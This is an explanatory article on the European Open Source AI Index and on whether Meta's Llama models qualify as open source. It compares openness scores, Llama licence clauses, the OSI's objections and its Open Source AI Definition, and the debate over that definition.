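# The European Open Source AI Index, Meta's Llama models and the dispute over the "open source" label

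## What the index measures

Since 2023 Meta has promoted Llama, its family of large language models (programs that generate text), as open source. Two outside groups reject the label. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, says Llama's licences do not qualify. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, who run a public database called the European Open Source AI Index, rate every version of Llama far below models whose makers publish their data and code. The OSI judges Llama by what its licences let people do, while the Radboud researchers judge it mostly by how much Meta has released and documented, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

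### Open source, from software to models

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit, and then usually compile it into a form meant for machines. Someone who has only the compiled form can run the program but will struggle to change it or see what it does. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten conditions that the distribution terms of open source software must meet. Most concern the rights a licence must grant, such as selling the software or giving it away, modifying it, and passing on the result. Point 2 requires the program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer to work on.

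Points 5 and 6 of the OSI's definition matter most for Llama. Under point 5, a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." Under point 6, it may not keep anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research (the OSI's own examples). The stated aim is to let as many people as possible contribute, and above all to keep out terms that block commercial use. A licence may remind users that export laws exist, but it may not write even those laws into its own terms. So a licence that shuts out one class of company, or bans a list of harmful uses, fails the definition whatever the reasons for the restriction.

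The OSI approves software licences, so nobody has to check ordinary software against ten conditions each time. As Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) point out in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, for a long time it was enough to check that the source code was available under an approved licence.

That shortcut doesn't work for a language model, because no single part of a model corresponds to source code. A developer writes training code and runs it on an enormous collection of text, the training data. This produces a base model, which consists of weights, the numbers the model has learned and needs in order to run. A base model is good at continuing a text but rather bad at following instructions, so the developer trains it again on tuning data, such as sample instructions with answers, or people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The public uses the resulting tuned model,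 which has its own weights. The documentation of all these steps may be anything from one blog post to hundreds of pages.

People disagree about which part of an AI model counts as its source. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) note that some say it is the training code, while others say the training data is just as crucial. There is also a decent case for the weights, because people who adapt a model usually tune its existing weights further, and only a few organisations can afford to repeat the original training. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code, and someone who wants to know whether a model learned from pirated books needs the data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* likewise concludes that a framework built for code does not simply carry over to this mixture of parts. The OSI published a separate definition for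 AI in October 2024.

### Who runs the index, and what gets in

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who study language technology at Radboud, founded the index. It began as an online table in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had prompted a rush of imitators. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) rated 15 of these projects on 13 features. By the 2024 paper, the founders were covering 40 text generators and six image generators and had added a fourteenth feature, the model card. They launched the present index on 24 February 2025, and the Opening up ChatGPT repository now carries a notice that the index supersedes it.

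A small team of academics and volunteers maintains the European Open Source AI Index, a non-profit resource, at Radboud's Centre of Language and Speech Technology. A Dutch Research Council grant to Dingemanse funded the work behind both papers. The index's listed supporters are the same council and Radboud's Centre for Language Studies, neither of which is a company selling AI models.

The team behind the European Open Source AI Index aims to include any instruction-tuned generative model that the responsible organisation describes or markets as "open" or "open-source", according to the readme of the index's *main-database*. According to a May 2025 description of the database, the index also includes models whose claim to openness is only implicit, such as DeepHermes, a tuned version of Llama.

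This rule can bring in products that may not belong on the list. In August 2025, Dingemanse (2025) added Lumo, an AI assistant from the privacy company Proton, because Proton called it open source, but found nothing about it to rate as open. Proton objected that Lumo is a service built on open models, not a model itself. Dingemanse kept the rating because Lumo lacked technical documentation, but granted that it might not be enough of a unified system to be listed. The rule also affects how to read the ranking. The older table kept ChatGPT at the bottom as a closed point of reference, but the current list has no such entry, so a low rank means low among models that someone has called open.

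### The fourteen dimensions

Each model gets a rating of open, partial or closed on each dimension. Anyone can propose ratings through GitHub, a code-sharing site. Under the European Open Source AI Index's *Contribution Guidelines*, proposals should include links to sources that justify the ratings. The maintainers review each proposal before accepting it. In the 2024 survey, the assessors relied only on what the models' makers had published.

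Availability covers five dimensions: base-model data, tuned-model data, base-model weights, tuned-model weights and training code. Under the readme's definitions, base-model data is "closed" if the sources are "not open for inspection or shared", "partial" if "some of the training data sources" are open for inspection or shared, and "open" if all of them are. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concede that their check of training data stays "relatively superficial", since even the developers of the most open models in their survey described their data instead of sharing it directly, often without explaining how they had processed it.

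Documentation has six dimensions. Two are whether the code is properly documented and whether the maker describes the hardware setup used for training. Another two are a preprint (a paper archived before peer review) and a peer-reviewed paper, each of which must cover all the major parts of the system to count as open. The last two are standard forms, the model card and the datasheet. A model card is a structured summary of a model's architecture, training and evaluation. A datasheet is a similar summary of a dataset, including how its makers collected and curated it, and the index uses the format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021. Liesenfeld and colleagues value such documents because they let users judge a system's assumptions and risks. They also observed that companies had been slower than scientists to adopt them.

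The remaining three dimensions come under access. The first is whether people can install the model as a package from a public software repository. The second is whether there is an API through which other programs can query the model, with no restrictions beyond those needed for security. The third is the licence. A project is "closed" on this dimension if it is "not licensed clearly" or uses no OSI-approved licence. It is "partial" if "only parts of the model and data sources" carry such a licence, "such as model weights". To be "open", the whole project must be covered by OSI-approved licences, "including all data sources and training pipeline code".

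The founders have changed the criterion for the licence rating twice. In 2023, only a "true open-source licence" earned full marks. In 2024, a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which permits free use and sharing but bans listed harmful uses, also counted as open, although such bans conflict with point 6 of the OSI's definition. Under the current rubric, only OSI-approved licences count, so RAIL no longer qualifies. This brings the index closer to the OSI on licensing. It also means that a model's licence rating can change between the old table and the new one even if its licence has not.

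The European Open Source AI Index (2025) describes YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, as open by almost all of its measures. The school published the base model's training data with a table of the mixture, and released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. It also documented the training code and procedures on GitHub and in a paper, and made the model available through Ollama, a tool for running models locally. The team noted that very few people were downloading it.

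### From ratings to a score

The older table turned ratings into a number by the simplest rule available: one point for open, half a point for partial, nothing for closed, and the same weight for every dimension. The maximum is 14. Suppose a company puts out a chat model that anyone can download but keeps most of the recipe to itself. Under the 2024 rubric it might fare like this:

| Dimension | What the invented company does | Points |
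|---|---|---|
| Training code | Keeps it private | 0 |
| Base-model data | Mentions only "public sources" | 0 |
| Base weights | Shares them, but not the training procedure | 0.5 |
| Tuning data | Publishes one dataset out of several | 0.5 |
| Tuned weights | Shares them | 1 |
| Code documentation | Offers none | 0 |
| Architecture | Describes it in part | 0.5 |
| Preprint | Covers some of the system | 0.5 |
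| Peer-reviewed paper | Has none | 0 |
| Model card | Leaves out the training details | 0.5 |
| Datasheet | Has none | 0 |
| Package | Posts code to run the model, but no versioned package | 0.5 |
| API | Sells access | 0.5 |
| Licence | Writes its own, with restrictions | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4.5 of 14** |

Meta would gain at most one point by replacing its own licence with an OSI-approved one, and two and a half by publishing all its training and tuning data with a full datasheet. It loses more than one point by withholding the training code, because that also leaves no code to document and takes half a point off the score for the base weights.

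The founders chose equal weighting "for simplicity and transparency" and suggest that someone who cares about what went into a model might count the data dimensions more heavily. It seems strange that a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the entire training corpus. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) report on a survey in which music AI researchers considered open code, model weights and documentation more essential than some other attributes.

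It is unclear whether the present index still uses this rule. The European Open Source AI Index ranks its models and offers the scores as a downloadable spreadsheet, but neither the listing nor the readme gives a formula. Small inconsistencies make it unwise to guess one. The site's filters cover only twelve dimensions, leaving out the package and the API, while the launch post mentions 15 features. Assessors may also leave a rating blank where a dimension does not apply, which would lower a model's score in a plain sum. Base weights now count as open if they are shared, whereas the 2024 rubric also required an open training procedure. Totals from the older table therefore apply only to that table. The individual ratings are public, in one file per model that anyone may reuse with a citation, so readers can weight the dimensions as they see fit.

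### Why not just check the licence?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse built the index this way because they think openness in AI is composite and comes in degrees. A model has many parts, and a developer can release some and withhold others. Each part can also be more or less open, as when a company publishes one tuning dataset out of five. They compare openness to press freedom, which the World Press Freedom Index assembles from separate measures of politics, law and culture, and contrast it with temperature, which is a single quantity. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* distinguishes between placing models on a spectrum, scoring them on criteria (as the Radboud work does) and simply calling each model open or closed.

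The founders admit that a score is already a simplification, and sorting models into open and closed loses even more detail. They object most to basing the verdict on one feature, whether downloadable weights or an approved licence. If everything depends on the licence, a company can release its weights, the part outsiders can learn least from, under an approved licence and keep quiet about the rest. The founders call this open-washing, which means claiming credit for openness while withholding most of what it requires. They compare it to what happened to fair trade coffee, which began as a grassroots effort to get farmers better terms. Within a decade Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted it as marketing, and sociologists found that big companies had co-opted the movement largely by weakening its standards. On this view, a single criterion leaves lobbyists only one thing to weaken, and they have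 more reason to try now that EU law treats open source models more leniently.

This is a good argument against treating the licence as sufficient, but it doesn't justify treating it as optional, which a sum of fourteen ratings comes close to doing. A model with perfect marks everywhere else and a licence that forbids commercial use would score 13 out of 14 and still fail point 6 of the OSI's definition. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, is a milder, real example. It stood third in the index in August 2026, although its weights carry a RAIL licence that bans certain uses, which the definition does not allow.

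## Llama 2 and the first objections, 2023

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which it called "the next generation of our open source large language model." Researchers had made more than 100,000 requests for access to the first Llama. Businesses could now build on its successor too, as Meta (2023) offered it "free of charge for research and commercial use" in the launch post. Meta argued that few organisations could afford to train such a model, so sharing one would let far more people experiment. It also thought the open approach was safer, because outside developers could stress-test the model and find its faults sooner.

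Meta released the weights of the base model and of versions tuned for conversation, plus some starting code. The models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to Microsoft (2023), Meta's preferred partner for the launch. Anyone who wanted the files from Meta had to fill in a form with their contact details. Meta did not release the training data. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) notes that Meta also withheld the code and the reward model from one stage of tuning. A reward model learns from people's judgements which answers are better, then scores the main model's answers during training.

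Meta did publish a long paper on Llama 2. Alek Tarkowski wrote in Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023) that it was detailed on training, tuning and safety but vague about the data. The paper on the first Llama had listed its data sources. He suspected that Meta had come to see its training data as a liability, which seems likely, since the sourcing of such data had become highly controversial within a few months.

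### The licence, clause by clause

Most of the licence looks like an ordinary open source one. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets anyone who accepts its terms use, copy, modify and redistribute the model worldwide for free. They own their changes, and must include the licence and a short attribution notice with any copy they pass on. But the agreement defines the licensed material as "Meta's proprietary Llama 2", which is odd wording given that the launch post was about open source.

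The best-known restriction requires a company to get a separate licence from Meta if it had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 2's release. Meta may refuse this licence at its sole discretion. The count includes users of all the company's and its affiliates' products, even those that don't use Llama.

Meta's user limit is a one-time test based on June 2023, the month before Llama 2's release on 18 July. A start-up with ten thousand users that June could grow to a billion and still not need Meta's permission. A company over the limit that June needs permission even if it later shrinks or uses Llama only in a small side product.

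Many summaries wrongly treat the 700-million-user threshold as an ongoing limit. In a table of model licences, *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes Llama as free for those with under 700 million users. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* tells readers that they need a separate licence to put Llama 2 into a product with 700 million or more monthly users. Vaughan-Nichols (2023) made the same mistake in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*, three days after the launch. The last two also wrongly apply the threshold to the product instead of the company.

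In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, published on launch day, Robison (2023) interpreted the clause correctly and identified the companies it probably covered. Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users earlier that year, forecasters expected TikTok to have about 834 million in 2023, and WeChat had passed the threshold in 2016. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Robison that the clause seemed designed to stop Meta's large competitors from benefiting. Meta declined to comment.

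Another clause, which affects far more people, bars licensees from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. By mid-2023 many developers were training small models on the output of bigger ones, a trend that Open Future traces to Stanford's Alpaca project. Tarkowski expected the ban to harm research on open models. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that the ban covers training any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", although the licence mentions only language models.

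Licensees must also follow Meta's Acceptable Use Policy, a long list of prohibited uses. Many of the bans are unsurprising, such as those on terrorism, child exploitation, fraud and malware. Some of the others cover whole industries: military and nuclear applications, controlled substances, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technologies or heavy machinery. In an example Meta gives, an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid.

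If a licensee breaks the rules, Meta may end the licence, and the licensee must then delete the model. A licensee who sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringes their copyright also loses the licence. The risk of losing the licence makes vague wording a problem. In the article by Vaughan-Nichols, the head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, asked whether a mass email might count as spam under the policy, or a critical article as defamation.

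### The objections and the welcome

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) responded with a short statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It welcomed the wider access to powerful AI but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions." The OSI argued that the licence violates points 5 and 6 of its definition of open source, which ban discrimination against groups and against fields of use. The user threshold restricts commercial use for some companies, and the Acceptable Use Policy rules out certain purposes. The OSI accepted that Meta might want to keep competitors out, but said that a licence that does so is no longer open source, and asked Meta to correct its claim.

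The OSI objected to Meta's ban on harmful uses because, it argued, nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. The OSI pointed out that Meta's restrictions cover areas where AI might do a lot of good, including critical infrastructure and controlled substances (morphine is one). It was also troubled by the requirement to obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

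Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, made a weaker argument. In remarks quoted by Vaughan-Nichols, he warned that the clause would also shut out a start-up that grew as big as Amazon, so someone with a tool that might solve world hunger would have to ask Meta first. This argument depends on misreading the threshold as a running limit. The formal objection still holds, because excluding a fixed set of companies is discrimination against a group, but the clause will never affect ordinary developers. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst of open source licensing, made a better comparison: "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook."

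The OSI's statement doesn't mention the ban on improving other language models. This is surprising, because training a rival model is a field of use like any other, and the ban applies to every licensee.

Some people in the open source world still welcomed the release. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, noted that the OSI had not approved the licence but called Llama 2 "a significant release of Open Technology" and saw it as a step towards moving AI "from the hands of the few to the many". Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Robison that the model was not fully open source but was much more open than other leading language models of the previous few years. *If it's not fully closed ML, it's open*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes Llama 2 as a victory for the open source movement, though "not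 technically open-source".

Brock and Lambert agreed with the OSI about the label but thought it mattered less than the access. They were probably right for a small company that wanted to run a chatbot on its own machines, since the licence gave it nearly everything it needed. Meta is more careful in its FAQ than it was in the launch post. Asked whether Llama models are open source, it replies, without a yes or no, that they come under "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse.

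### Llama 2 beside BLOOMZ and Pythia

Even a perfect licence would have told outsiders nothing about how Meta made Llama 2. For that, the Radboud researchers compared it with BLOOMZ, which BigScience produced by tuning BLOOM, its multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Pythia-Chat-Base is a useful third case. The company Together made it by tuning Pythia, a base model from the research group EleutherAI. The older Radboud table, which gives one point for open and half a point for partial, rates them as follows:

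| Dimension | Llama 2 Chat | BLOOMZ | Pythia-Chat-Base-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Closed | Open | Open |
| Base-model data | Closed | Open | Open |
| Base weights | Partial | Open | Open |
| Tuning data | Closed | Open | Open |
| Tuned weights | Partial | Partial | Closed |
| Licence | Closed | Partial | Open |
| Code documentation | Closed | Open | Open |
| Architecture | Partial | Open | Open |
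| Preprint | Partial | Open | Partial |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Model card | Partial | Open | Partial |
| Datasheet | Closed | Open | Partial |
| Package | Closed | Closed | Open |
| API | Partial | Open | Closed |
| **Total (of 14)** | **3.0** | **12.0** | **9.5** |

Llama 2 doesn't get full marks on any criterion. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that Meta shared only scripts for running Llama 2, while BigScience published the code it used to train, tune and run BLOOMZ. Liesenfeld and colleagues report that BigScience trained BLOOM on almost 500 datasets, about 1.6 terabytes of text and code in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Meta described its training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and said none of it came from Meta's products or services.

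The tuning data differ in the same way. BigScience tuned BLOOMZ on xP3, a public collection of prompts and datasets. Meta used more than a million human comparisons between pairs of answers and released none of them. BLOOMZ has a peer-reviewed paper on its tuning, nine pages long with a 114-page appendix, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *BLOOMZ* entry. Other researchers published a peer-reviewed estimate of BLOOM's carbon footprint. As of 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse knew of no peer-reviewed paper documenting Llama.

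The licence accounts for only half a point of the nine-point gap between Llama 2 and BLOOMZ, so the Radboud verdict on Llama 2 hardly depends on the OSI's objection.

The ratings for tuned weights look doubtful. Llama 2 gets half a point because of Meta's request form, but Open Future pointed out that the licence lets anyone repost the model where no form is required. BLOOMZ also gets half a point, although Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that its tuned weights are openly available. Giving both models full marks would leave the gap between them unchanged.

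Pythia-Chat-Base loses most of its points on documentation. It has no peer-reviewed paper, and its preprint, model card and datasheet are all incomplete. But it is the only one of these models with full marks for its licence.

In a summary of their work for an OSI webinar, Liesenfeld and colleagues called Llama 2 "the least open of all 'open' models" and BLOOMZ "a paragon of openness". When they stopped updating the older table, three models described as open scored lower than Llama 2, including two built on it. In the newer index's August 2026 ranking, Pythia was eighth and Llama 2 was 103rd out of 123.

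### Is BLOOMZ open source?

BigScience released BLOOMZ's code under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence, and the weights under the RAIL licence it drafted for its models (BigScience, 2022). *BLOOM* (2022) counts 13 use restrictions in the RAIL licence and presents them as a compromise between unrestricted access and responsible use. Users must obey these restrictions and impose them on their own users.

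RAIL is more generous than Meta's licence in that it has no threshold for large companies, no ban on using the model to improve other language models, and an irrevocable copyright grant. It is also more intrusive, because BigScience reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise", and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. RAIL allows use only for lawful purposes, and the OSI objected to a condition of this kind in Llama 2. The OSI's case against Meta's Acceptable Use Policy therefore also applies to BLOOMZ's weights.

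In a guide for the index, Dingemanse (2024) calls BLOOMZ's open source claim "well-founded" but finds that Llama cannot be called open source "under any reasonable definition of the term". Dingemanse argues that BigScience opened up its data, code and documentation, whereas Meta opened little beyond the weights, but acknowledges that neither model is fully under an OSI-approved licence. The guide names Llama 3.1 as its subject, but takes much of its evidence from the paper and licence of Llama 2.

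This is a good argument that BLOOMZ is much more transparent than Llama 2, but not that it is "open source". The OSI's definition is surely reasonable, and BLOOMZ's weights don't meet it. The verdict is justified only if good disclosure can make up for a restricted licence.

The guide's comparison of the two licences has a similar problem. RAIL, the BLOOMZ licence, requires users to state clearly that a text is machine-generated, while Meta only forbids them to pass it off as human. Dingemanse calls Meta's rule "a much lower bar", which is fair if the aim is responsible use, but RAIL's stricter rule ought to count against BLOOMZ if the aim is freedom for users.

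A better defence of BLOOMZ is that RAIL covers the weights, while the training code is open source by the OSI's definition and BigScience has documented the data in detail. A group with enough money could in principle train a similar model from scratch and release it without RAIL's restrictions, which nobody could do with what Meta published. Those restrictions still apply to the model people download, however.

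Tarkowski, of Open Future, thought a future standard for open source AI might accept restrictions meant to prevent harm, but should not accept clauses that protect a company from its competitors. BLOOMZ's licence could pass under that rule, while Llama 2's would still fail. This position is consistent, but it requires changing the definition the OSI was applying.

The Radboud researchers were also inconsistent in rating RAIL. Their table gave BLOOMZ only a partial mark for its RAIL licence, even though their 2024 rules counted RAIL as fully open. A full mark for the licence would have raised BLOOMZ's score to 12.5, tying it for first place with OLMo 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo is a better example of openness, since the same table gives it full marks for its code, data, weights and licence, but it only came out in 2024.

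## Llama 3 and the contest over a definition, 2024 to early 2025

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 and again used the label "open source". Seven weeks later, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse published their survey of text and image generators. They adjusted the criteria for image generators, for instance by giving credit to developers who document how a system filters prompts. They also included OpenAI's DALL-E as a closed image generator for comparison.

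Among the text generators, OLMo, BLOOMZ and AmberChat had most of their data, code and documentation published. Roughly the bottom third offered little beyond weights, and models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low. Most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their training data. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion was very open. Outsiders had been able to audit its training images and had found legal problems and disturbing content, which helps explain why a company might prefer not to disclose its training data.

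In Radboud University's *'Open-washing' generative AI*, Dingemanse gave a reason to care about training data. If a company announces that its model can pass the bar exam, nobody can tell how impressive that is without knowing whether the answers were in the training data.

But the survey is also weakest on training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse note that developers combine and edit huge collections in ways that are hard to retrace, and sometimes add data from users' conversations. They also accept that some data should stay private, at least until someone has checked it for images of child abuse.

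Their claims about motives are less well supported. They describe Meta's one-line account of its data as "clearly designed to minimise legal exposure". That may well be right, but public documents don't show why a company withheld information.

*Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open* (Gibney, 2024) reported the ranking in *Nature*. Meta did not respond to Gibney's request for comment. Google replied that it called its Gemma model "open" rather than open source, and that existing open source concepts don't always apply to AI. The article overstates the case against open weights in its statement that outside researchers "cannot inspect or customize" such models. Fourteen other models in the Radboud table were built at least partly on the first two versions of Llama, so people could customise it.

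### Why Llama's score went down, then up

In the final version of the older table, OLMo 7B Instruct leads with 12.5 points out of 14. It loses one point for having no peer-reviewed paper and half a point on its API. Llama 3 has 2.5 points, half a point less than Llama 2, and only two models described as open have lower scores. Llama 3.1, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, has 4 points.

Llama 3 lost its half point because Meta launched it with a blog post and no paper. Its other ratings match Llama 2's, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say the two models do not differ in openness.

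Llama 3.1 gained a full point because Meta published an installable package. It also gained half a point each for training code and code documentation, but lost half a point on tuned weights. Without the package it would have scored 3.0, behind Google's Gemma 7B Instruct at 3.5. Meta earned no points for data in any version.

Two of these changes look like mistakes. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.1* entry, in the newer database, Meta's repository contains only code for running the model, and Llama 2 got no credit for that. The entry marks down the base weights and the tuned weights for the same reason (users must accept Meta's licence), yet the older table rates the base weights partial and the tuned weights closed. The two apparent errors cancel out. A third rating seems harsh. Meta published a technical report this time, which according to the entry gives some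 details of the architecture but none about the data. A preprint that covers part of a system would normally earn half a point, as Llama 2's did.

### Does the ranking depend on the weighting?

The older table counts all fourteen dimensions equally, so counting only some of them could give a different result. The "availability" row below includes the licence, as in the older table.

| What counts | OLMo 7B Instruct | BLOOMZ | Pythia-Chat-Base | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
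|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (14) | 12.5 | 12 | 9.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Availability (6) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training and tuning data (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base and tuned weights (2) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Documentation (6) | 5 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Package and API (2) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Llama comes last on availability, data and documentation, so equal weighting does not explain its low rank. How open it looks depends mostly on whether someone wants to use it or to know how Meta made it, and it compares better on the criteria that matter for getting a model and running it. On weights alone, Llama 2 and Llama 3 tie with Pythia-Chat-Base, whose tuned weights the table marks as closed. On the package and the API, Llama 3.1 ties with OLMo and beats BLOOMZ.

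The weighting distorts other scores in the table more. Tulu V2 70B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by tuning Llama 2, scores 8.0 because the institute released its own code and tuning data. Meta never disclosed Llama 2's training data, but Tulu loses only one point for this. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warn that developers who build on Meta's models inherit the gaps in disclosure, but a simple sum of points barely reflects this.

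### Meta's case

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the company's argument in an open letter published with Llama 3.1. His main comparison was with Linux, which overtook big technology companies' closed versions of the Unix operating system because anyone could modify it and it cost less. Zuckerberg expected AI to go the same way. He argued that developers could tune Llama on their own data, run it without sending sensitive information to a supplier, pay less than for a closed model, and avoid depending on one company that might change its terms.

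In the letter, Zuckerberg was frank about what Meta stood to gain. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. Meta doesn't rely on selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Zuckerberg had told investors that February, in remarks quoted in *What is open source AI?* (Davies, 2024), that open source software often becomes an industry standard, and that Meta can then more easily build other people's improvements into its products.

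Zuckerberg also repeated Meta's 2023 argument that open models are safer, and added that wide access would stop power from concentrating in a few companies.

Much of this is true of Llama. Tuning a model, running it privately and switching suppliers require the weights and permission to change them, and Meta provides both to nearly everyone. These uses don't require the training data. The comparison with Linux is weaker, because Linux's source code is public and its licence doesn't prohibit particular uses or exclude very large companies. The safety argument is only partly right, because outsiders can test downloaded weights for bad behaviour but can't trace that behaviour to training data they haven't seen.

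### A better licence, with a naming rule

With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped the Llama 3 licence's ban on using Llama or its output to improve other language models. This was probably the most useful change it had made to the licence. A developer could now use the largest Llama to generate thousands of worked answers and train a small model of a different family on them.

The line-by-line comparison in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* shows that Meta attached a condition by extending its naming rule at the same time. Under the Llama 3 licence, anyone who distributed a model built from Llama 3 itself had to begin its name with "Llama 3". The Llama 3.1 licence required the name to begin with "Llama" and extended the rule to models trained only on Llama's output. The small model in the example would therefore have to carry Meta's brand if its developer distributed it, but not if they kept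 it in-house, even if it contained none of Meta's weights.

Meta also narrowed the rule on displaying a "Built with Llama" notice, which now applies to products that contain Llama rather than all those that use it. It kept the threshold of 700 million users but set a new cut-off date, so a company that had passed the threshold since 2023 could keep using Llama 2 yet need permission for Llama 3.1.

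The Radboud table rated Llama's licence as closed both before and after the change. That is consistent with the rubric, but a reader who follows only the scores would see Meta rewarded for an installable package and not for giving developers a new freedom.

### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. Until then the OSI had judged Llama by its licence alone. The new definition keeps the licence test, which requires four freedoms: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it. It also requires disclosure of the materials people need to study and modify the system properly.

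Developers must release the parameters and the complete code they used to train and run the system, including the code for filtering the data. They must also provide "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". This means a full description of all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It also means a list of all data that is publicly available or that others can obtain, including for a fee, and where to get it.

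The definition does not require developers to release all their training data. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gives the example of medical AI. A hospital could train a model on patient records and describe them in detail without publishing them, and another hospital could then assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. The OSI adds that the law often permits training on data but not sharing it, and that works in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. It argues that open source AI would be confined to a tiny niche if it could use only data that everyone may share.

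The FAQ is stricter than the definition in one respect, because it requires developers to share any training data that others may freely copy and reshare. The definition requires only a list of public data and where to find it, and the OSI acknowledges that links go dead.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. The OSI thought BLOOM, the base model of BLOOMZ, would probably pass with different legal terms. Llama 2 failed, along with models from Microsoft, Mistral and Elon Musk's Grok project. The OSI stresses that these results are not certifications.

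The OSI's assessments mostly agree with the Radboud ratings. The one odd exception is Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which the OSI also expected to pass if its terms changed. The older Radboud table marks the training code of both Falcon models as closed, which should disqualify them whatever their terms.

Meta rejected the definition. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson told The Verge, in a statement that Axios reprinted in *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). Meta said earlier definitions don't cover the complexities of today's models, and that it would keep working with the OSI and other groups. According to Davies, Stefano Maffulli of the OSI said that Google and Microsoft had stopped using the term for models that didn't qualify, but that talks with Meta had produced nothing.

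Meta's criticism of the older definitions had some merit. The OSI had written a new one for much the same reason, and Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, agree that people often misapply ideas of openness taken from software. But this criticism explains at most why someone might argue about training data. It doesn't apply to the user threshold or the list of banned uses, which would be just as restrictive in a licence for ordinary software.

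### Too lax, or too strict in the wrong way?

*The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) counted at least 20 organisations that had endorsed the OSAID, including Mozilla, Suse and the Eclipse Foundation, but also described a growing number of critics, most of whom wanted more openness. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) wrote that the moment software freedom advocates "have feared for decades" had arrived. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. He argued mainly that training data is the source code of a neural network, since it is how the model gets programmed, so a definition that lets developers keep it secret makes no sense.

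The OSI replied that people write source code and can reliably rebuild a program from it, whereas even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run. People who want to change a model don't necessarily go back to the data, and the OSI's volunteers had rated the training and data-processing code as more important for that purpose.

Schneier overstates the secrecy, because the OSAID requires the full training code and a detailed description of any data that stays private. His objection still has some force, because the exemption covers data that developers cannot share "for explainable reasons", and a company could always cite the risk of copyright suits as one. If most of the data is exempt, it is hard to see how even a very skilled person could build an equivalent system from the description.

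The Radboud researchers shared the worry about data but also questioned having a yes-or-no definition at all. While the OSI was drafting its definition, they joined a thread on its forum called *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. They warned that a definition vague about data risked being "toothless", and repeated their case for rating openness by degrees. They also wanted BLOOMZ's RAIL licence to count towards openness, or at least not against it.

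Another participant in the same thread couldn't see how degrees of openness would discourage open-washing, since more meanings of "open source AI" would make it easier for companies to make misleading claims. OpenForum Europe likewise insists in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that open source has always been a yes-or-no question.

Davies described Llama 3.1 as "partially open source, according to the OSI definition", because people can download and customise it. The OSI's definition has no such category, and the description favoured Meta. Courts and procurement officers also need to know whether a model qualifies as open source. A score of 4 out of 14 doesn't settle that without a pass mark, and lobbyists could attack a pass mark as easily as a definition.

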